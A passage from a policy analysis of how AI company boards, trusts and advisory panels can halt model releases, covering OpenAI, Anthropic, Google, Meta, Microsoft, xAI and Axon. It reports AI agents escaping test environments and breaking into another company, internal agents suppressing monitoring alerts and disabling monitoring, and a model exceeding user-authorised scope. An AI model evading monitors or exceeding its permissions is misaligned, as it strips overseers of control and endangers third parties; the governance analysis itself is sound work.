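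The responders therefore discounted a warning when they judged that the tests could continue despite evidence that something was wrong. The warning was limited, though, because nothing in this account suggests that they expected an attack on another company. It is less clear how much of the warning reached senior managers. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its software for checking models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour was not running on these evaluations, and it might have given the people in charge stronger evidence.

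Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know what the committee had heard beforehand. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told it about the earlier failures to contain the agents. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards, which is a sensible job but comes too late to have prevented the incident.

A stronger veto would not fix the weakness that the incident exposes. If directors hear about a problem only once employees consider it serious, they will not hear about problems that employees wrongly dismiss. The committee would need to receive reports of problems directly, for example through a rule that any escape from a test environment be reported to its chair within a day.

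California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of having "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Only "ignored" implies that OpenAI saw the signs. Attorney General Bonta called the attack entirely foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His claims are still allegations, and warning signs are easier to recognize in hindsight.

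In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California's suit appeared to single the company out for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. Models made by Anthropic and Meta did break into other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain answers that those incidents began with test environments that an outside contractor had misconfigured, whereas OpenAI's agents defeated the barriers meant to contain them and OpenAI had noticed part of the problem early.

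### GPT-6 Astra: released at the Critical level

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, so its danger was known when the company released it in September 2026. The committee could have halted the release, so it must have either approved Astra or decided not to intervene.

The Preparedness Framework contained no detailed safeguards for models at the Critical level. OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level, but it designated Astra as Critical without having done so. Not For Private Gain criticizes the company for improvising its protections when it needed them. Because there was no written standard, the committee had to judge for itself whether the new protections were enough. That is much harder for part-time directors than checking whether management had met written requirements.

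OpenAI can fairly reply that it had paused some of its work on Astra in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, cites both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which added about 20% in computing overhead. Accepting that overhead suggests that OpenAI did not intend to ignore the danger.

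There was also evidence against relying too much on monitoring. In September, Not For Private Gain mentioned a rumour that a technique used in Astra made the model harder to monitor. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, later gave the rumour some support. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter addressed to the committee among others, they mention that one of them had investigated a drop in how well people could monitor the written reasoning of "Astra-class models". The committee may have known of this drop and found the other protections sufficient, or it may not have known.

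According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This suggests that a reviewer should have asked what would protect the public if the monitoring failed, though it does not prove that the public release was a mistake.

Present evidence therefore does not show that the release of Astra was a failure of the committee. The committee may have insisted on some of the protections, or it may have accepted management's account without much inquiry. Outsiders would have seen the same result in either case.

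### GPT-6.1 Astra: a model held back

Later in September, on the eve of its developer conference, OpenAI dropped its plan to release Astra's successor because the model had done worse in safety tests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, added that the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised. OpenAI had planned to release it in October.

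This is the clearest known case of OpenAI giving up a planned release for safety reasons. Press accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI and do not describe an order from the committee. The case cannot be one of the two formal requests Kolter mentioned, because he testified four months earlier.

Management had its own reasons to hold the model back. The company had apologised for one serious incident that summer and was still answering questions about it, and an agent that exceeded its instructions in customers' systems could have caused another. Management could therefore have delayed the release to protect the business, without a veto from the committee. The committee may still have influenced the decision if executives expected it to refuse, but fear of regulators or bad publicity could have had the same effect.

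OpenAI went on to release other models in the GPT-6.1 series. The *Safety* list on its website includes a safety report for one of them, GPT-6.1 Terra, dated 26 October. The decision therefore applied to one model rather than to everything developed alongside it, as a working review should.

### Part-time directors without known staff

The criticism that matters most for the committee's daily work is that it has too few resources. All its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation.

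Taylor's remark makes some sense, because a safety laboratory inside the nonprofit would duplicate work that the company's researchers can do with better access to the models. The 2024 arrangement also promised the committee regular contact with the company's safety and security teams, but those teams report to the management that the committee oversees. Even two or three people who worked only for the committee could read the raw test results and ask employees why they had dismissed a warning.

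The teams that inform the committee have been changing. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure shortly before the Hugging Face attack. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreements' first year, treats the disbanding as fact, which the evidence does not establish. Even a reorganisation that kept every employee could temporarily disrupt the information the committee receives.

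OpenAI admitted outside researchers in November 2026, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They may give the committee another source of information if they can report to it directly.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

The agreements required a second director, besides Kolter, to sit only on the nonprofit's board. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation instead announced two new directors for both boards, David Vélez of the Latin American bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the American bank BNY. Both run companies that buy OpenAI's services. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors at that time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One was D'Angelo, an original member of the committee, whose company Quora is a major OpenAI customer.

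OpenAI can answer that Altman is the only director who works in its management and that customers are not owners. A customer might even want a safer product. Directors who sit on both boards see the company's plans early, which could help the nonprofit. But a director who discusses revenue at a company board meeting will find it hard to forget the figures when the nonprofit's board meets. Under the agreements, directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety questions, but nobody can observe whether they do.

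OpenAI met the requirement for a second separate director on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, when Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board. The OpenAI Foundation also placed him on the Safety and Security Committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led OpenAI's research on preventing misalignment from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center and worked for the US government's AI testing institute. He remains an adviser there but takes no part in its work on OpenAI or its evaluations of models.

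In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He argued that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become very fast. He also warned that developers train agents by rewarding success, which may teach the agents to evade human control and hide what they have done. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it acted well.

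Someone with those views is less likely than most directors to share management's habit of explaining away bad results. He also has the technical knowledge to question a test instead of accepting its summary. But he is only one member of the committee, has no known staff there, and owes his colleagues a discretion that outside critics don't. He asked the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, and his appointment alone doesn't provide that evidence.

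*OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a public relations exercise, since it came amid the uproar over Hugging Face. The timing does look convenient, but the new director published an estimate of the risk of catastrophe on the day he joined, and a company that wanted only good publicity could have chosen someone who didn't.

### Promises still outstanding

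The agreements also require the company to publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain wrote in September. The coalition wanted the report to explain when the committee had delayed a model and what it had known before the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI separately said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Its safety page lists neither the revised framework nor the annual report among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026, although the company could have published them elsewhere. On 18 November, OpenAI described its safeguards for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Such an explanation is useful, but the committee also needs written requirements that management must meet before releasing a model at the Critical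 level.

California, which negotiated the committee's powers, may obtain some of the missing information through its lawsuit against OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit to which the committee belongs. Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates, and his office says the company has not answered detailed questions about its security incidents. If the case proceeds, his lawyers can demand the committee's records and question its members under oath about what they knew in June.

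## Can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust stop a release?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no general power to hold back a model. Its main power is to choose directors, who can overrule management. But the trust fully controls only three of the board's seven seats, and it can fill a fourth only with the consent of a committee that the company's founders will probably control. No public record shows the trustees delaying a release or forcing a change to one.

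### The trustees and their seats

Anthropic created the trust in 2023 to keep investors' interests from displacing the company's public purpose. Anthropic says the trustees hold no equity, receive pay only for their time, and choose their successors in consultation with the company. In July 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, a global health leader who chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court; and Ben Bernanke, who ran the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reported that the company planned to appoint a fifth.

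The trust owns one Class T share, a special class of stock. The trustees cannot sell the share and it earns them nothing, but it lets them elect and remove some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original plan, under which the trust would choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted that the trust's appointees became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

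Anthropic changed this plan before it sold shares to the public in November. It described the new arrangement in its S-1, the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect another three. The founders hold a majority of those shareholders' votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

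Stock exchanges normally expect independent directors on a nominating committee. Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of its board. Reuters, in a report carried by KSL, found that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. Her seat lets her help limit the trust's power over the board.

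Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told DT Next's *Corporate experiment* that the changes "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed. That seems fair while an independent director holds the seventh seat, because the founders' committee can protect that director from removal but cannot pick a replacement without the trust. If the seat becomes vacant, the committee can keep refusing the trust's nominees, and the trust would then have chosen only three of the six remaining directors.

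### How a warning would reach a vote

Suppose Halden, the hypothetical company whose model sometimes copied customers' passwords, had a trust and board like Anthropic's. Two weeks before the launch, a trustee learns that managers have blamed the test software for the 3 bad runs out of 2,000.

The trustees can raise concerns about a release with the chief executive and the directors. Anthropic describes advising the board and leadership on AI's risks as part of the trust's job. If management still wants to go ahead, the trustees need four directors to vote for a delay, and they cannot tell even their own appointees how to vote. Directors owe their duties to the company, although TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* said in 2023 that they won't easily forget who nominated them.

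If the directors are unconvinced by the warning, the trustees can replace three of them with people who take it more seriously. Those three still need a fourth vote to stop the release. If the seventh seat is empty and the founders' three directors are opposed, the vote is tied, the motion fails, and management's decision to release stands.

Trustees would rarely replace half a board over one launch. They would have to find suitable candidates within days, persuade them to join during a dispute, and give them time to understand the evidence. OpenAI's nonprofit board had a similar problem in 2023, when its main sanction was to dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic's trust cannot even do that directly. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President", and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reaches the same conclusion from the prospectus.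 The trust would first need a board majority, which could then dismiss the chief executive.

### Conflicting reports of a veto

Four days before the prospectus became public, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important company decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Accounts of the prospectus describe narrower powers. NDTV Profit reports that the trust acts through the board's membership and generally has no vote on other shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* likewise describes the power to elect and remove directors, and notes that the trust does not manage daily operations.

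The two accounts may be compatible. "Generally" leaves room for exceptions, and the trust may have a say over some large corporate changes, such as changes to its own rights. The 2023 arrangement also entitled it to advance notice of certain key company actions. But that only entitled it to be informed, and shareholders would not ordinarily vote on a model release, which is a management decision. The accounts of the prospectus therefore support the view that the Class T share gives the trustees no veto over releases.

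Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a small power to stop a release. Version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the Trust's approval when the case for a release relies heavily on the risks of rivals' models. However, executives prepare that case and can avoid the requirement by basing it on other grounds. The company can also rewrite the policy.

### The founders' share

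The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus gave the founders no special share. A later amendment added one, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compares the seven drafts. NDTV Profit describes the listed company's five classes of stock as follows.

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share |
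| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |
| F | Founder LLC, which belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general shareholder matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None on general matters, except where the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes its own group of directors |

The Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many ordinary shares the company issues, and it has no expiry date. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore control it. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are cast in the same proportion as all other shareholders' votes.

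The share lets the founders choose the three directors who are neither the trust's three nor the seventh, and their influence over the nominating committee gives them some influence over who the seventh is. Several founders are also the managers whose decisions the board would have to overrule. According to Financial Express, each founder owned more than 240 million ordinary shares, including certain stock options, at the end of September. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but a delay would still reduce the amount they could keep or give away.

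The Class F share could also help founders who want to postpone a model, because investors angry about the delay cannot vote out the founders' directors. Anthropic told buyers that they could not change the result of an election "regardless of how they vote". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, the company also warned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests. But the share also makes it harder for anyone else to make the founders hold back a model.

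When most of the founders have left, the Class F share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will make a hostile takeover of the board slower. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run the company from then on. The trust is weakest now, while the founders are deciding how quickly to build and release their most powerful models.

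### Overruling the trust

The trust's powers could also end. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that described Anthropic's structure as preferable to OpenAI's but identified a "kill switch" allowing a large enough majority of investors to end the arrangement.

An online analysis, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, quotes what may be the relevant clause from the company's pre-listing charter. One of its two routes required separate approval from the founders, from at least half of the earliest preferred stock, and from 75% of the votes of most other preferred stock. The other required 85% of all voting shares, excluding the trust's. Investors usually exchange preferred stock for ordinary shares when a company lists, so these thresholds have probably changed.

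Mowshowitz reads the new prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees' Class E stock lets them vote only on limited matters, which may include changes to the trust. If so, the power to end the trust has shifted from outside investors towards people who work at Anthropic. That could protect the trust. DT Next reports that some employees want Anthropic to train new models more slowly, and they might refuse to help the founders remove a trust that got in their way. But employees also own stock or hope to, and they report to the people who would be asking for their votes.

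### Who decides on a release

Under version 3.0 of the scaling policy, the trustees normally hear of a release decision after executives have made it. Under an earlier version, they received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company went ahead. Either way, they depend on documents that the company's staff write. If a report described the 3 bad runs as a software fault, a trustee would have little reason to ask for more information.

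The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Press accounts of Anthropic's prospectus do not describe this committee as having a right to halt releases, which OpenAI's committee has. Narasimhan runs a drug company, so he has long experience of regulators delaying expensive products. But neither man is an AI researcher, and both have other commitments, so they would need their own staff to examine raw test results.

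The committee may still be the trust's best route to an effective veto. A board majority could bar management from releasing any model above a stated level of danger until the committee explicitly approves it. The trustees cannot impose that rule, but they can look for directors who would vote for it.

### The pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of the scaling policy, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, also dropped its pledge to pause when protections were inadequate. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's recent conduct, described the change as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Calvin also objected that a second framework, which Anthropic wrote to supplement the policy, has no binding rules on internal deployment.

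At the time, the policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees could advise against dropping the pledge but could not block the change. Their appointees did not become a majority of the board until April, two months later, so the trust could not have relied on them to outvote the other directors. There is no public record of what the trustees advised. They may have objected and been overruled, or accepted the company's argument about careless rivals.

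The loss of the pledge weakened the trust, though the trust kept all its formal powers. While the pledge was in force, a trustee or director could ask whether the protections were adequate and, if they weren't, remind management of its promise to stop. That is much easier than persuading executives, without such a promise, that they should lose several months to a rival. The pledge was not a binding veto either, since the company could change it and did, but breaking or rewriting a public promise has consequences.

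Mowshowitz infers from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow the pace of frontier development on its own. He writes that the company will admit embedded evaluators but wants any wider slowdown to cover the whole industry. The prospectus also warns that the company could delay or abandon opportunities to serve its public purpose. These positions are compatible because postponing one product hurts the company much less than falling behind in the research that produces the next one.

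### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Amodei, in his reply to Calvin, later listed the delay among the choices Anthropic had made for safety. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, but he thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see.

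No published source attributes the decision to the trustees or to a vote of the directors they had chosen. At the time, the trust's board majority was either days old or not yet in place. The decision applied only to outsiders, since Anthropic's staff were already using the model.

The case is good evidence that Anthropic's managers will sometimes give up revenue because of a danger they believe is real. It does not test the trust, because the trust had no known disagreement to settle. As with GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders cannot tell whether executives also expected their overseers to object.

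### Choosing directors or judging models

Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its membership fits that description. The four trustees named in July have experience in economics, law, health and security, and none is known mainly for technical work on AI safety. In 2023 the trustees included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Someone with his background could look at a strange test result and say which further test would explain it. The current trustees would probably have to ask someone else, and the most obvious people to ask work for Anthropic. METR, which has an agreement with the company, might give them a second opinion if it could report to them directly.

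Anthropic has described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". That description fits if the check is meant to work over years. Directors oversee the safety research budget, the choice of chief executive, the rules on internal use and the scaling policy, none of which a veto over public releases would cover. On this view, choosing the directors is a stronger power than refusing a model, because it can influence decisions that nobody thought to list in advance.

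This argument is right about how far the trust's power reaches, but it mostly leaves out how quickly the trust can act. The trust is well suited to dealing with managers who repeatedly and knowingly accept too much risk, since trustees can see that pattern and gradually change the board. It is poorly suited to cases where the company discounts a warning about a particular model, because someone then has to read the evidence and insist on another test before the launch date. It would rarely find an undetected danger, because it runs no tests.

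One commenter discussing an older critique, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, distinguished bodies that are ineffective by design from those that are ineffective in practice. The trust has power by design because it can replace three directors without anyone's permission. Its effectiveness in practice depends on whether the trustees would ever use that power against founders they know and respect, and so far they have only made appointments.

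### After the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The founders' new share took effect with the listing, because the company had planned to issue it immediately before the offering. No report since then describes a further change to the trust's powers or a dispute between the trustees and management.

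The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a statement accusing Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win trust while retreating from earlier commitments. The statement's supporters, who included the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, also objected to the February revision. The statement puts some public pressure on the trustees to show what they do but gives them no new authority.

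Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). On a public market, investors can mark down Anthropic's shares within minutes of the company announcing a delay. The trustees own none of those shares, which gives them an advantage over almost everyone else involved in the decision. Anthropic must now disclose amendments to its charter, so the public would learn if the company formally reduced the trust's powers, but not necessarily if management refused a trustee's request for a delay.

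## What have company advisory panels achieved without a veto?

Advisory panels have changed a few product decisions, most clearly at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. No panel is publicly known to have held back a frontier model. At Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, outsiders may test a model or advise on its risks, but no published rule gives them a vote on its release.

### How four developers review releases now

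Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm without added protections. Google may publicly release a model that reaches one only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The same rule covers high-risk uses inside Google when the danger comes from misalignment or automated AI research. The framework does not identify this function, but Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at DeepMind that approves model releases. There seems to be no public list of the forum's members and no public example of it refusing a release.

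Google also has an AGI Futures Council, on which its senior managers sit with directors of Alphabet, its parent company. The council makes recommendations about long-term risks and leaves individual launches to other forums. Before releasing Gemini 3, Google gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from private evaluators such as Apollo Research. Google DeepMind promises to involve outsiders only "where required or appropriate", so in most cases it decides when to involve them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the company's safety framework, calls the framework's new one-paragraph section on governance "thin".

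In August 2026 Google was preparing to move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs division, which also handles lobbying. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. The same people would still approve releases, but the move could affect what they are told.

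At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve a model, order more tests or require further protections. The Chief AI Officer supervises the director, so a director who wanted to refuse a release might have to overrule their boss. Outside experts join the risk assessment "where appropriate". Employees can report a breach of the rules anonymously, but their reports go to the same two officers as well as an internal governance team. Meta also promises to publish its test results and its reasons for each closed or open release. Critics can use that material, but it may come too late to affect the launch.

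Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) leaves the final decision to the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates. Staff must first argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. Internal experts who are independent of the development team decide when to have outside specialists run tests or check Microsoft's own. This is a useful precaution because it stops the people who built a model from choosing its examiners. But these procedures help only if Microsoft follows them, and it bypassed its joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI when it tested GPT-4 in India.

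The least information is available about xAI. The framework that xAI (2026) adopted on 30 June makes an acceptable level of risk a condition of public release, but it does not identify who judges the risk or mention any outside reviewer of releases. An earlier version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), at least listed third-party review among its subjects. No public document gives anyone outside xAI's management a say over a release.

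These gaps are common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the fuller frameworks published since then sometimes lack independent audits and clear decision authority.

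Outside auditors may soon have a larger role at three of the four companies. Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as corporate self-policing. Microsoft was not among the signatories that met officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The auditor's stated job is to monitor model safety and does not include approving releases.

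### Google's external council, 2019

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). It ended the council nine days later, on 4 April.

Google's council had eight members and was to meet four times that year and make recommendations, according to DIGIT. Its topics would have included military uses of AI, its use by authoritarian states, and algorithms that treat groups of people differently. The council had no veto, and Google dissolved it before its first meeting, so it never had the chance to examine a product or object to one.

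Google employees objected to one member of the council, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition for her removal, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. They cited her comments on transgender people and immigration. Alessandro Acquisti, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had already resigned from the council on 30 March, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*.

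Google abolished the whole council instead of replacing one member. It promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions, and using outside testers for Gemini 3 is one of them. But the later AGI Futures Council draws its members from Google's management and Alphabet's board, so a dispute like the one in 2019 is much less likely.

Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher whom Google appointed to the council, did not believe the company wanted it only for show. In *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, she told KQED that companies such as Google and Microsoft worry about liability and want to show that they tried to build their products properly. If she is right, a panel can have some influence before it objects to anything, because a company that wants to appear careful would want to avoid criticism from its own advisers.

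### Axon's ethics board, 2018–2022

Axon created its ethics board in 2018 and appointed outside experts in law, computing, policing and civil liberties. The board could only advise, but it published reports on its advice.

In its first report, in June 2019, Axon's advisory board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify using it on police body cameras. The board wanted the technology to be much more accurate, and equally accurate for people of different races and sexes, before anyone reconsidered. Axon agreed not to sell the feature for the time being. This was a real concession, but it cost Axon only possible future sales, since the company did not have to withdraw a product.

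Axon's restraint lasted about six and a half years. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had started testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon could fairly argue that the technology had improved since 2019 and that the board's original advice had depended on how accurate the technology was. But by then most of the people who had given that advice had left the board over a dispute about drones.

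Axon had consulted the board about a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would use only where they might otherwise fire a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the trial. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop such attacks, as part of a system that would include live camera surveillance.

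This plan went far beyond the one the board had rejected. Board members learned of it shortly before the announcement and pleaded with the company to hold back, according to their resignation letter. Axon announced it anyway, and the board criticised the plan publicly. On 5 June the chief executive, Rick Smith, said Axon was pausing the project. Nine members, most of the board, announced their resignations the next day.

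Axon's managers had already heard the objections, so they had either discounted the warning or knowingly accepted the risk. The board's private vote did not stop them, but public criticism led to a pause within three days. The resignations do not fully explain the pause, because many people outside the company also condemned the plan and Smith announced the pause before the members' letter appeared, though he may have known they were about to leave. Axon promised only a pause, and the members who resigned had no say in what it would do next.

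### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, has more formal power than either of the other panels. Under its charter, Meta must obey the board's decision to remove or restore a particular post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but need not follow. Meta pays for the board through a separate trust, which makes it harder for the company to cut off the money after an unwelcome decision.

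In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board issued a binding order to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. It also made a non-binding recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

The board has had more trouble examining Meta's products. In 2021 it reviewed Donald Trump's indefinite suspension and asked the company, then called Facebook, 46 questions. Facebook declined to answer seven and answered two only in part. Some of the unanswered questions concerned whether the platform's design had made Trump's posts more visible. The board recommended an investigation into how that design might have contributed to the violence at the US Capitol, but it could not order one. It upheld the suspension but told the company to replace the indefinite penalty with a defined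 one. Facebook chose two years, and Trump got his accounts back in early 2023.

In September 2021, a few months after Facebook's Oversight Board ruled on Trump's suspension, the Wall Street Journal revealed how widely the company used a separate system to review posts by prominent users. The board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about the system during the Trump case. Even a review body that can issue binding orders may depend on journalists to learn which questions it should have asked the company.

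Meta's Oversight Board also cannot prevent changes to the rules it applies. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. Three months later, the board criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily, but they stayed in force. The board has no role in approving Meta's AI models either. It could order Meta to remove a harmful image that a user had made with a model and posted on Facebook, but the model would remain available.

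### Publication, reputation and resignation

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design of such a panel into five questions: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and the resources it needs. Overseeing model releases is one of the responsibilities the paper considers. Binding decisions are only one part of the design. The Oversight Board has the strongest legal structure of the three panels, but its responsibilities do not include product releases. Axon's board could not make binding decisions, but the company consulted it about products before selling them.

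Axon's board got much of its influence from publishing its recommendations. A company can ignore a private recommendation without consequence, but once the board publishes it, journalists, customers and employees can repeat its specific objection. Publication also makes the company's answer public, so people can notice if the answer changes. This is why outsiders could see in 2025 that Axon had departed from its earlier position on face recognition.

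The members' reputations made those objections credible. Axon could not easily dismiss experts it had chosen and whose presence it had used as evidence of its good intentions. Members with careers elsewhere also had little to lose by criticising the company. But a reputable panel's silence can also help the company, because the public may take it for approval of products the panel never saw.

Resigning is the strongest public objection that members can make. It suggests that they are sincere, because they give up their access and whatever influence they had. Government advisers have also resigned in protest, as when members of an FDA panel left after the agency approved a drug against their advice.

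But members can carry out a threat to resign only once. Suppose a mass resignation would cost a company 10 in lost sales and recruits, and releasing each of three products against the panel's advice would earn it 3. If the members would resign over any one of them, the threat can deter the company from releasing any, because even all three together would earn only 9. But if a fourth product would earn 15, the company gains 5 by overriding the panel, even after the members resign. It can then release the other three as well, because nobody remains to resign.

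A company can appoint a new panel, as Axon did later in 2022, but it will choose the members knowing that the previous ones resigned. The members who stay may also be the least inclined to object. At Axon, eight members had opposed the drone trial and nine resigned, so most of the critics probably left. Members could resign one at a time to make the threat of resignation last longer, but a single departure attracts less attention and leaves the remaining critics with fewer votes.

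By contrast, a panel can publish objections repeatedly, to one model in March and another in June. An objection can affect a release only if the panel sees the evidence before the launch and has the right to publish without the company's consent, except for details that would help an attacker.

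## Do government testers and outside evaluators change release decisions?

Unlike most advisory panels, government testers and outside evaluators often get to test a model before customers can use it. Developers have fixed flaws these reviewers found and changed an experiment on their advice. But none of the reviewers can veto a release, and no published account describes a developer cancelling a planned launch because one of them objected.

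### Two institutes that depend on invitations

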